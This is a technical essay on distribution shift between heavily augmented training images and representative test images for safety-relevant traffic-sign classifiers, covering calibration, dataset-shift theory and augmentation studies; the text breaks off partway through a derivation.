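# Distribution shift between augmented training data and representative test data in safety-relevant perception

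## How training and test images come to differ

A camera-based classifier is a computer model that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. In a car, it may classify traffic signs, and misclassifying a stop sign can lead to a crash. The classifier is usually a neural network, which learns from labelled example images instead of following rules written by an engineer, so nobody can specify in advance what it will do with every input. Engineers estimate its error rate by running it on other labelled images. This estimate applies to the road only to the extent that those images resemble the ones the camera will capture there.

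Rain, haze, darkness, backlight, dirt on the lens and motion blur all degrade an image, and engineers call these conditions quality deficits. Severe deficits are rare, so an ordinary collection of photographs contains few examples of them. Developers therefore often use augmentation, which means altering existing images to make new ones while keeping their labels. They may add artificial rain or dirt to clean images far more often than a driver would encounter real rain or dirt. If they then test the trained classifier on images in which each deficit is about as frequent as in service, there is a distribution shift, which means that the model is tested or used on a different distribution from the one it learned from.

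The shift follows from two reasonable requirements for training data that can conflict. *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software* (Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández, 2019) calls for training data that reflect the intended scope of application and also cover the relevant quality deficits comprehensively. If a steamed-up lens affects one in a hundred images on the road, a training set of a thousand images with the same proportion has only about ten examples, which is hardly comprehensive. Raising that number to several hundred would make steamed-up lenses far more common in the training set than on the road.

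An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system has to work. It may include night driving and heavy rain without stating how common they are. The frequencies of the conditions make up the operating distribution. A test set is representative when its images are new to the classifier, are correctly labelled and show each condition in proportion to its frequency in that distribution.

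### A traffic-sign study

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a public collection of cropped photographs of road signs. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) compiled its 51,840 images, in 43 classes, from about ten hours of video recorded on German roads. Some of the images have low contrast, motion blur or reflections. But the team filmed only in daytime, in March, October and November 2010, so the collection contains no images taken at night.

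Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, used the training part of this benchmark, which has 39,209 images in 1,307 series, each series showing one sign as the car approaches it. They randomly divided the series into three datasets. They fitted the models on the training set (522 series, 15,660 images). They kept the calibration set (392 series, 11,760 images) out of training and used it to correct the uncertainty estimates, where uncertainty is the probability that the classifier's answer for a given image is wrong. The test set, as large as the calibration set, was used only for evaluation.

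The separation matters because uncertainty estimates based on data from model development may suffer from overfitting and be too low on new data, as Kläs (2018) warns in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI*. Splitting by series also matters, because neighbouring frames of one sign look nearly alike. Stallkamp and colleagues had already kept all images of a sign in one set, since otherwise the sets would not be statistically independent.

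Groß and colleagues then added nine deficits to the pictures: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, steam on the lens and motion blur. For the training images, they applied each deficit separately at low, medium and high intensity, which produced 409,440 images. For the calibration and test images, they drew at random from 2.7 million realistic settings, built from weather records and street locations. Each setting determined which deficits appeared together and how strongly. They treated every series this way 28 times, which produced 329,280 images in each of the two sets, though the test images show only 392 different signs. Steam on the lens therefore appears regularly in the training images, regardless of how often it occurs on German roads. The calibration and test images can also combine deficits such as darkness, rain and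 a dirty lens, which the training images do not.

An augmentation of this sort changes an image pixel by pixel and leaves its label the same. In the method of Jöckel and colleagues, one layer sets the opacity of the deficit at each pixel and another sets its colour. A pixel with the value $x$ becomes $(1-a)x + ac$, where $a$ is the opacity (between 0 and 1) and $c$ is the covering colour. Natural-looking random noise gives dirt its irregular outline. For motion blur, the method blends the image with a shrunken copy of itself. Deficits affect one another, so steam on a lens looks darker at night, and dirt on a sign makes it reflect less light from the headlights.

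The classifier in the study, a convolutional neural network (a type widely used for images), was right on 91.7% of the complete augmented test set. This result is not directly comparable with the 99.46% that Stallkamp and colleagues report for the winner of the benchmark's 2011 competition, because the winner was a committee of several networks, trained on other data and tested on the original images. Groß and colleagues used a single network loosely based on a design by Arcos-García, Álvarez-García and Soria-Morillo, whose own network is first on *Results*, GTSRB's official leaderboard, with 99.71%. These two networks also differ in design and were trained on different images. The difference of about eight percentage points therefore reflects the model and the data as well as the deficits.

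The study also did not isolate the effect of the mismatch between training and test images. It examined how to combine successive views of a sign and attach a dependable uncertainty to the result, and it tried only one training mix (the shares of clean images and of each deficit in the training data). Isolating the effect would require training a second network of the same design on the same number of images with realistic settings, then comparing the two networks on the same test set. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) does not isolate the effect either. It uses simulated drives through a town, with weather that varies uniformly in the training data and representatively in the calibration and evaluation data. But it uses the training data to build the uncertainty model, and the person detector relies on weights learned from another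 dataset.

### How augmentation changes the learning goal

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $P$ the joint distribution of the two. The expected risk of a classifier $f$ is its average loss over that distribution:

$$R(f \mid P) = \int \ell(f(x), y)\, dP(x, y)$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of misclassification (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*). Accuracy is one minus this risk, so it depends on the distribution $P$ from which examples are drawn. Since nobody has access to $P$, training minimises the average loss over $N$ examples meant to mimic it.

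He, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation Revisited*, trace what an alteration $g$ does to this scheme. Each training pair $(x_n, y_n)$ becomes $(g(x_n), y_n)$. The images now follow another distribution, $P_{aug}$, and training minimises the loss under $P_{aug}$ in place of the loss under $P$. With a mild alteration, such as a small shift of the picture, the two goals nearly coincide. With a drastic one they can lie well apart. For a classifier trained on augmented images, He and colleagues derive an upper bound on the risk under the original distribution, which holds with probability $1-\delta$:

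$$R(f_{aug} \mid P) \le \hat{R}(f_{aug} \mid P) + O\!\left(\left(\frac{V - \log \delta}{M N}\right)^{\alpha}\right) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the average loss on the training sample, $V$ measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, $M$ is the factor by which augmentation multiplies the data, and $\alpha$ lies between ½ and 1. The middle term shrinks as $M$ grows, which is the benefit of more images. The term $\varepsilon$ depends on how much harder the augmented images are than the original ones, in the sample and in the population, and He and colleagues assume it is small. The leading term is the error on the original images, so a low error on the augmented images is useful only if the error on the original ones is also low. The bound overstates the benefit of augmentation because it treats thirty rainy copies of one stop sign as thirty separate signs. It also yields no usable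 number for a real network.

In this derivation, $P$ stands for clean images like those in academic benchmarks. For a car, the target is instead the distribution of images encountered in operation. The engineer therefore has to distinguish between the distributions of the collected photographs, the augmented training images and the images encountered in operation. Adding darkness to a daytime collection brings the training images closer to operation in the conditions they cover, but darkening every third image may move the proportion of dark images further from that in operation.

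### Shifts in inputs, in class frequencies and in meaning

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define dataset shift as a difference between training and test in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and they classify cases by what changes and what stays the same. In covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Amos Storkey (2009) illustrates this in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* with smoking and lung cancer. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk for a person with given habits. A model that has learned the true relation between habits and risk therefore needs no adjustment.

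If a model is too simple to capture the relation everywhere, however, its best fit depends on where most of the data lie, as in Storkey's example of a straight line fitted to curved data. Much of the dispute about training mixes is about whether an image classifier resembles that straight line or a model that can capture the whole relation. Adding rain images to the training data should not reduce accuracy on clear images if the classifier is flexible enough and has enough examples of every condition. With limited capacity or data, it may get better in rain but worse in clear weather.

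In prior probability shift, the class frequencies change but the appearance of each class stays the same. For example, a car that moves from motorways into a town passes more stop signs, but the signs look the same. Such a change can move the best decision boundary. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, two equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions centred on −1.5 and 1.5 on a single measurement, and the best boundary is at 0. If the share of the class centred on 1.5 rises to 80%, the best boundary moves towards the other class (to about −0.23 if both distributions have a variance of 0.5). A classifier that keeps the old boundary then makes more errors than necessary.

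Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. Kläs mentions that Germany introduced, changed or abolished more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. A picture of a changed sign may need a label that no older training image supports, and augmenting those images with rain or dirt cannot fix this.

A surplus of degraded training images best fits what Storkey calls mixture component shift, in which the data come from several sources, each with its own characteristics, and only the proportions of the sources differ. Storkey also describes a "dataset shift by design", in which developers discard examples of common classes to balance the training data. Multiplying rare deficits similarly changes the proportions of conditions instead of classes. Covariate shift fits less well, even though a stop sign in the rain is still a stop sign. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve that term for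 problems in which the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, whereas the type of traffic sign arguably determines the picture. Prior probability shift does not fit because the class frequencies need not change.

This kind of shift can affect the relation between image and label, but only where the condition is hard to recognise. For example, a small image might show either a sharp 30 or a blurred 80. The 80 is more probable when blur is more common, so a classifier trained on too many blurred images will overestimate that probability. The problem disappears where the condition is obvious from the image, and Storkey observes that the shift matters less the easier it is to tell the sources apart.

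Recent work on subpopulation shift uses the same idea. In the notation of Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, the training distribution is $\sum_k \pi_k^{tr} P_k$ and the test distribution $\sum_k \pi_k^{te} P_k$. The groups $P_k$ are the same in both, and the shares $\pi_k$ differ. The risk in the test is then the average of the group risks, weighted by the test shares:

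$$R_{te}(f) = \sum_k \pi_k^{te} R_k(f)$$

*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) states this result for two groups, assuming that each group looks the same in both datasets. The traffic-sign study only partly meets this assumption because its combinations of deficits differ. *Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach* (2025) allows the shares to vary over time but requires every component to have occurred somewhere in the training data. Images collected only in daytime and not augmented don't meet this requirement for night driving.

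### One classifier, two scores

The mix of conditions in a test set can by itself change a classifier's measured accuracy. In an invented example, a classifier is right on 98% of clear images, 90% of rainy ones, 85% of dark ones and 60% of those taken through a steamed-up lens. Its accuracy is about 83% on a test set with equal shares of the four conditions, but about 96% on one with shares of 80, 12, 7 and 1%, which are meant to match operation.

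| Condition | Accuracy | Errors per 10,000 images, equal shares | Errors per 10,000 images, shares of 80, 12, 7 and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 50 | 160 |
| Rain | 90% | 250 | 120 |
| Darkness | 85% | 375 | 105 |
| Steamed lens | 60% | 1,000 | 40 |
| All images | – | 1,675 (83.3% right) | 425 (95.8% right) |

The classifier and its accuracy in each condition are the same in both columns, but the error rate is about four times as high in the equal mix as in the operating mix. Steamed lenses account for 60% of errors in the equal mix and 9% in the operating mix, where clear images cause more errors than any other condition only because there are so many of them.

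The share of each condition in the mix can even change which model scores higher. A second model that is right on 97% of clear images and 75% of steamed ones, and equal to the original in rain and darkness, scores higher on the equal mix (86.8% against 83.3%) but lower on the operating mix (95.1% against 95.8%). A developer who picks a model by its score on heavily augmented images may therefore pick the one that makes more errors on the road, though perhaps fewer in the condition that worries a safety engineer most.

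### Calibration and the Brier score

Uncertainty estimates also depend on the mix. They are calibrated when they match the observed error rates. For example, among all images with a stated uncertainty of 10%, one answer in ten should be wrong. Estimates below the observed rate are overconfident, and estimates above it are underconfident. Kläs points out that a single estimate cannot be checked for calibration, because a single answer is either right or wrong. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) accordingly describes calibration as a property of a whole dataset.

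In the invented example, an estimator that reports 4.25% for every image is perfectly calibrated on the operating mix, where 425 answers in 10,000 are wrong, but overconfident on the equal mix, where the error rate is 16.75%. An estimator fitted to the equal mix would report 16.75% and be underconfident in operation, so a car that relied on it might brake or hand over control unnecessarily. An estimator that reports 2% for clear images, 10% for rain, 15% for darkness and 40% for steam is calibrated on both mixes, provided that it recognises the condition and the error rate within each condition stays the same.

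The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a stated probability and what happened. If $u_i$ is the stated uncertainty for image $i$, and $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the score is the average of $(u_i - e_i)^2$, and lower is better. Groß and colleagues split it into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{variance} - \text{resolution} + \text{unreliability}$$

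The variance is $\bar{e}(1-\bar{e})$, where $\bar{e}$ is the overall error rate. It depends only on the classifier and the test images, so no method of estimating uncertainty can improve it. On the shortened series of ten images that Groß and colleagues used for scoring, the network was wrong in 7.89% of cases, which gives a variance of about 0.073.

To compute the other two parts, one sorts the images into groups with the same stated uncertainty. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's error rate and the overall error rate, weighted by group size. It is high when the estimates separate easy images from hard ones. Unreliability is the average squared distance between each group's stated uncertainty and its actual error rate, and it is zero for calibrated estimates. Groß and colleagues separately report the portion of unreliability due to overconfidence, which is usually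 more dangerous than underconfidence in a safety-relevant system.

On the example's operating mix, the variance is 0.0407. The constant estimate of 4.25% has no resolution and no unreliability, so its Brier score is also 0.0407. The discerning estimator has a resolution of 0.0029 and scores 0.0378. This improvement is small, but the estimator is much more useful because it identifies the images on which the classifier fails four times in ten. On the equal mix, the same estimator scores 0.1193. It is still perfectly calibrated and its resolution is higher, at 0.0202, but the variance has increased more, to 0.1394. Brier scores from test sets with different mixes are therefore not comparable, and a worse score does not necessarily mean worse estimates.

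All these figures come from testing a fixed classifier on different images. Changing the training mix can also change the classifier, and with it the accuracy in each condition. Kim and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation with TabPFN, a model for tabular data. When two of the four groups made up 90% of the training data and the test groups stayed balanced, accuracy on the worst group fell to about 31%, while the mean over the groups was about 66%. The simulation involves no images, so its results are weak evidence about accuracy in rain or steam. It does show that a model can perform poorly on a group that makes up a small share of the training data, and that an average can hide this.

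## The case for training on every kind of degraded image

The case for heavy augmentation starts with a shortage of degraded images. Suppose again that steam covers the lens in 1% of images. Steam usually stays on a lens while a car passes a sign, so only about five of the 522 training series used by Groß and colleagues would show a sign through steam. Those five would cover at most five of the 43 classes, leaving at least 38 with no steamed example. Even if all classes were equally common, a developer would have to film about 43,000 series to get ten steamed series of each class. Augmentation can add steam to images of every sign already in the collection.

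A rare condition also has little effect on the training loss, because the loss is an average over all images and few of them show that condition. In the invented example above, halving the errors under steam would lower the error rate on the operating mix by 0.2 percentage points, the same as reducing the error rate on clear images from 2% to 1.75%.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, call the problem low-data drift. It arises when some value $v$ of an attribute $a$, such as "steamed" for the state of the lens, is much rarer in training than in the test:

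$$p_{train}(y^a = v) \ll p_{test}(y^a = v)$$

One remedy is to give rare images more weight in the loss. If a developer wants steam to count as 10% of the data instead of 1%, each image with steam counts about ten times. This adds no new signs. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of methods for showing that a learned model is fit for use, also warns that such weighting can be ineffective for deep networks that train for many passes over the data.

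Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. Under low-data drift, the most consistent gains came from pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of images. Hand-designed augmentation helped when it imitated real variation in the images. For example, random colour changes were essential on two datasets of artificial scenes but harmful on images of cells. However, all values of an attribute were equally common in the tests, whereas some road conditions are more common than others.

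Adding training examples of a rare group does not always improve performance on that group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a group's share of the training data is crucial to its performance in some cases and irrelevant in others, and proposes to predict which from how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation. Rare conditions are also not necessarily hard ones. The data in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) come from more than 60 countries. Clear weather dominates, with 176,238 sequences, while hail and thunderstorms are rare. The system missed the highest share of signs in fog (0.72%), but it missed a smaller share in heavy snow (0.27%) than in clear weather (0.52%), probably because cars drive more slowly in snow and the camera records more frames of each sign. A classifier that judges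 single images would not have this advantage.

### What assurance documents ask for

Published guidance supports covering every quality deficit more clearly than it supports giving each one a particular share of the data. Jöckel and colleagues, for instance, call for data that are "comprehensive with respect to relevant quality deficits" without specifying proportions.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out how to argue that a learned component is safe enough to use. It requires developers to state what makes their data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For balance, they must "specify the required distribution of samples in the data sets", which need not mean equal shares. A dataset with the same number of images per class can still be unbalanced in a feature such as the weather. The guidance gives the example of a model for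 detecting kidney failure that doctors would use for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. Developers who cannot obtain a balanced set must record and justify the imbalance. A developer could therefore specify equal shares of all deficits or the shares found on the road, and would have to defend either choice.

The need for complete data is a stronger argument for augmentation. One of the guidance's examples is a system that must recognise 43 classes of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. A systematic check would reveal, for example, that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. According to the guidance, most practical systems cannot cover every combination. Where developers cannot feasibly gather enough real samples, the guidance prescribes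 augmentation, and developers must justify that the simulated conditions reflect reality well enough.

Such a grid grows quickly with the number of deficits. The study by Groß and colleagues uses nine, and if each is either absent or present at one of three intensities, there are $4^9$, or 262,144, combinations for every sign. Their training images show one deficit at a time, so they contain 27 of the degraded states. It is therefore feasible to train on every kind of deficit but not on every combination, and the approach relies on the network to handle combinations after learning the individual deficits.

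*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* distinguishes completeness, which compares the dataset with the intended domain of use, from balance, which concerns only how features are distributed within the dataset. The survey also notes that even samples that are very unlikely in operation can make a dataset more relevant. Its example is adversarial inputs, images that someone has altered slightly to mislead a classifier. Training on them with the correct labels can reduce misclassification. This gives some support for over-representing rare deficits in training data, though only by analogy. According to the survey, an imbalance in a feature is easy to detect, but how it influences a model and how to correct it are open problems.

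### Affinity and Diversity

A common objection to heavy augmentation is that altered images should stay close to the original distribution. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, tested this idea with two measures. Affinity expresses how far an augmentation takes images away from what a model has learned. One trains a model $m$ on clean images, applies the augmentation $a$ once to each image in a validation set $D_{val}$, and compares the model's accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ on the altered set $D'_{val}$ with its accuracy on the clean one:

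$$\text{Affinity} = \mathcal{A}(m, D'_{val}) - \mathcal{A}(m, D_{val})$$

If a network trained on clean signs correctly classifies 98% of clean images but 60% of the same images with added steam, steam has an Affinity of −38%. An Affinity of zero means that the change doesn't affect the model's accuracy, however different the images look to a person.

Diversity expresses how much variety an augmentation adds. It is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation, averaged over its random choices:

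$$\text{Diversity} = \mathbb{E}_{D'_{train}}[L_{train}]$$

The reasoning is that more varied images are harder to fit, so the loss stays higher. High Diversity is not enough by itself, because blacking out every image would also keep the loss high but teach the model nothing.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny photographs in ten classes, and 223 on ImageNet, which contains about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Most were single operations, such as rotating an image or masking part of it. Neither Affinity nor Diversity alone predicted which augmentations would help. Accuracy increased with Affinity when Diversity was the same, and generally increased with Diversity when Affinity was the same.

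Several augmentations with an Affinity below −15% still raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by more than two percentage points over the baseline of 89.7%. One of them rotated half the images by 45 degrees. Training on unrealistic images can improve accuracy even on ordinary ones. However, the gains on ImageNet were small, and neither test set contained rain, darkness or steam.

The share of altered images mattered too. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues raised the probability of a 60-degree rotation from 10% to 90%, Affinity fell steadily, but accuracy peaked at an intermediate probability. "In quantity" therefore doesn't mean "as much as possible", at least for this operation. Timing also mattered. Turning every image upside down throughout training lowered accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so only for the first third and then switching to clean images raised it above the baseline.

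Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also tested augmentation without increasing the number of distinct images. They altered each image once and reused the result, rather than altering it afresh each time it came up. Almost every augmentation then gave lower accuracy than training on clean images. The benefit seems to require additional distinct images, which fits the argument from shortage. Groß and colleagues met this condition by making many different versions of each training image.

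### How far exposure carries

Training a network on one kind of degraded image can leave it unprepared for another, even when the two look much alike to people. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate ResNet-50, a standard network design of the time, on each type of distortion, using photographs in 16 everyday classes. Each network beat human observers by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to the 6.25% expected from guessing when tested on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. A network trained on uniform noise did similarly poorly on salt-and-pepper noise.

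Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on all distortions except one, in equal proportions. A single network reached high accuracy on all eight conditions in its training data. Accuracy on the omitted kind of noise was only 11 to 14%, whereas a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. Both results favour including every deficit, because one network can learn many of them together, but training on seven or eight may do little to prepare it for one that is missing.

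These are older results from networks trained from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet. Pixel noise is also a harsher and less natural test than rain. Later methods helped networks generalize better from the kinds of degradation they were trained on to kinds they had not seen.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed to mix many mild alterations instead of applying a single strong one. Their method sends an image $x$ through three chains $c_i$, each made of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels. It then blends the results with one another and with the original:

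$$x_{augmix} = m\,x + (1 - m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

The weights $w_i$ are random and add up to one, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An extra loss term penalises the network when its predictions for the original image and two such mixtures differ.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions, including fog, snow and motion blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. They excluded operations that overlapped with these corruptions from training, so the gains did not come from training on the tested corruptions. Averaged over four network designs, the error rate fell from 29.0% with standard training to 12.5%. The error on clean images did not rise (5.4% before, 5.1% after). For one network, they also added the method's components step by step. Random chains of operations alone reduced its error from 26.9% to 17.0%,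 and the complete method reduced it to 11.2%, so variety accounted for most of the gain.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, questioned how general such gains are. An augmentation can resemble a test corruption without sharing its name. Overlaying several shifted copies of an image, for instance, produces something like motion blur. To measure the resemblance, they used the last hidden layer of a trained network, which represents an image as a list of numbers. For any alteration $t$, let $f(t)$ be the average change that it causes in this list. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest of many sampled augmentations:

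$$d = \min_{a} \lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \rVert$$

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, one for each possible selection from nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, schemes closer to the corruption usually gave fewer errors on it (the rank correlation between distance and error exceeded 0.6). Brightness was an exception, which limits the usefulness of this distance measure for darkness in traffic images.

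They also built ten new corruptions that looked different from those in ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, but were just as hard. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to part of an image, lost most of its advantage over standard training, while AugMix kept more than half of its advantage.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions |
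|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (a recipe found by automated search) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| AugMix with DeepAugment (alterations made by a second network) | 41.0% | 48.3% |

A broad mix of augmentations helps somewhat with unforeseen deficits, but a known deficit should have a close counterpart in the training data. Adding one usually does little harm. Mintun and colleagues found that many augmentations dissimilar to a given corruption raised the error on that corruption much less than a few similar ones lowered it.

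In another experiment, they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (also called salt-and-pepper noise) and tested them on the noise. The error stayed low until the share of noisy images had fallen almost to zero. This appears to weaken the argument that rare deficits need a large share of the training images, though the result may not carry over to collected images, because a small share of them contains fewer distinct examples. With augmentation at a share of 1%, 100 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would still present about 50,000 noisy images, drawn from much of the collection. If a camera fleet encounters steam 1% of the time, every pass repeats the same few images of steamed signs. A rare deficit probably needs enough distinct examples before it needs a large share, and augmentation can provide them without making the deficit common.

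Adding more ordinary images to the training set is unlikely to fill the gap. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, used an image generator to create training and test sets with a chosen degree of overlap. When they doubled the number of training images from the same range, a network's drop in accuracy outside that range stayed essentially the same. Augmentation reduced the drop in all the models they tested, but a drop of around 10% remained.

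### Results on driving images

Results vary more in studies of road scenes. *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations*, a technical report by Hammam, Sreedhar and colleagues (2024), describes a procedure from the company neurocat. Engineers first find the operating conditions in which a model performs poorly, then imitate these conditions in clear images, retrain the model, and test it on real images of the same conditions.

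Their first test was on object detection, in which a model has to locate objects as well as name them. They trained the model on 2,000 clear images and tested it on 1,000 clear and 1,000 rainy ones. They measured performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

| Training images | Score on clear images | Score on rainy images |
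|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 0.245 | 0.221 |
| Clear, with random mirroring | 0.257 | 0.233 |
| Clear, mirrored and with added rain | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Clear, each grouped with three rainy versions | 0.263 | 0.239 |

Mirroring alone, which has nothing to do with rain, produced two thirds of the best improvement on rainy images. The best method also improved results on clear and rainy images by the same amount (0.018). The benefit seems to come mostly from more varied data in general, with little specific to rain. One reason may be that the "rainy" test images included scenes where the rain had stopped and only the road was wet.

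The second test was segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel a class such as road or pedestrian. The score on rainy images rose from 0.374 to 0.536, while the score on clear images fell from 0.728 to 0.648. The rainy test images came from a different collection than the clear ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rain. Hammam and colleagues tried several ratios of augmented to real images, but evaluated only the best one on the test images. Their results therefore show that added rain can help a great deal, but not how much of it a developer should add.

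There are fewer results for traffic signs. An experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) divides images from the ten largest classes of GTSRB into dark and bright ones. A model learned from the data how to turn dark images into bright ones, and its output was used as augmentation. Ordinary classifiers were right on about 50% of the test images, and training with the generated images improved this by 10 to 20%. The work describes the dark images as taken at night, but Stallkamp and colleagues filmed GTSRB only by day, so the dark images presumably show signs in shade or dull weather. The experiment still suggests how badly a sign classifier can fail when one kind of lighting is missing from its training data. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), which compares AugMix with learned alterations on signs in snow and rain, also argues that learned variation can bring training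 data closer to real conditions.

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) added real images of one adverse condition at a time to clear training images and tested the models in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For every condition except fog, its own images were the most useful. Models did better in fog after training on snow or rain than after training on fog. This agrees with Mintun and colleagues that training on one condition can help with another, but it also means that the most useful images for a deficit are not always images of that deficit.

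The benefit can also depend on the kind of object. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025), an image generator added weather to the training images. The detection score for traffic signs in rain rose from 0.057 to 0.076. For pedestrians in rain it fell from 0.151 to 0.102, although the margins of error for these two scores overlap. For signs at night it stayed at 0.100. *FrozenDrive* (2026), however, reports clear gains at night. A driving model trained with generated images detected objects better and made smaller planning errors than one trained only on normal weather. The quality of the generated images may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

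In the largest of these recent experiments, *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) added simulated fog to a training set of 270,000 clear driving images to test whether more varied fog could make up for fewer images. They conclude that varied artificial fog is valuable as a first stage of training, before a model trains on real fog. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they stopped altering images partway through training. In both cases, the augmented images helped even though they did not determine the mix of data in the last stage of training.

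## The case for keeping training data close to operation

Training on a surplus of degraded images can reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. If the best answer depends on how common rain is, a network trained on too much rain can get clear images wrong. The surplus could also use up the network's capacity, make it ignore fine detail, or tune its internal scaling to the wrong images. Experiments support some of these explanations much better than others.

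### A faint stroke

Suppose that two speed-limit signs, 30 and 80, are equally common, and that an image is so small that the only clue to the number is a faint stroke. In clear weather, the stroke appears on 2% of 30s and 20% of 80s. Rain can imitate the stroke on a 30 and hide it on an 80, so in rain it appears on 40% of 30s and 10% of 80s. If $\rho$ is the share of rain in the training images, an ideal classifier that sees only the stroke learns this probability:

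$$P(30 \mid \text{stroke}) = \frac{0.02(1-\rho) + 0.40\rho}{0.22(1-\rho) + 0.50\rho}$$

With half rain, this is 0.21/0.36, or 58%, so the classifier answers 30. With 5% rain, it is 0.039/0.234, or 17%, so the sign is an 80 with a probability of 83% and the classifier answers 80. The answer switches from 80 to 30 when rain makes up more than 37.5% of the training images. For images without a stroke, the classifier answers 80 after training on half rain and 30 after training on 5% rain. If it rains 5% of the time on the road, a classifier trained on half rain therefore gives the less likely answer for every image, with or without a stroke.

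The harm vanishes if the image also reveals the weather $w$. An ideal classifier then learns a separate probability for each kind of weather:

$$P(30 \mid \text{stroke}, w) = \frac{P(\text{stroke} \mid 30, w)}{P(\text{stroke} \mid 30, w) + P(\text{stroke} \mid 80, w)}$$

The share of rain no longer appears in the formula. A stroke means a 30 with a probability of 9% in clear weather and 80% in rain for any training mix that includes both kinds of weather, with both signs equally common in each.

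| What the classifier sees | Rain in training | Accuracy in clear weather | Accuracy in rain | Accuracy in operation (5% rain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke only | 50% | 41% | 65% | 42.2% |
| Stroke only | 5% | 59% | 35% | 57.8% |
| Stroke and weather | 50% or 5% | 59% | 65% | 59.3% |

Training on the realistic mix also has a drawback, because the classifier that uses only the stroke correctly classifies only 35% of images in rain. A classifier that can also detect the weather avoids this problem, so for an ideal learner the mix matters only under deficits that are hard to recognise, such as slight blur or thin haze. A real network has limited data and may behave differently.

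### Correct labels can still do harm

A model too simple to fit both clear and rainy images has to compromise between them. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that this explains the tradeoff in deep networks, which can fit even randomly labelled images perfectly. They show that adding correctly labelled examples can raise the error on ordinary data even when the model class contains a perfect model, because there are too few examples to identify it.

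Their argument uses a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Suppose that the correct weights on two features are 1 and 0, and that the ordinary training data contain no information about either weight. Among all models that fit the data, the training method picks the one with the smallest weights, so it sets both to 0. Now add one correct example in which both features equal 1. The two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest solution is ½ for each. The first weight has improved, but the second has become worse. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the average squared values of the features in ordinary data, and the features are uncorrelated, the expected squared error changes as follows:

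$$\lambda_1 \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac{1}{4}(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$$

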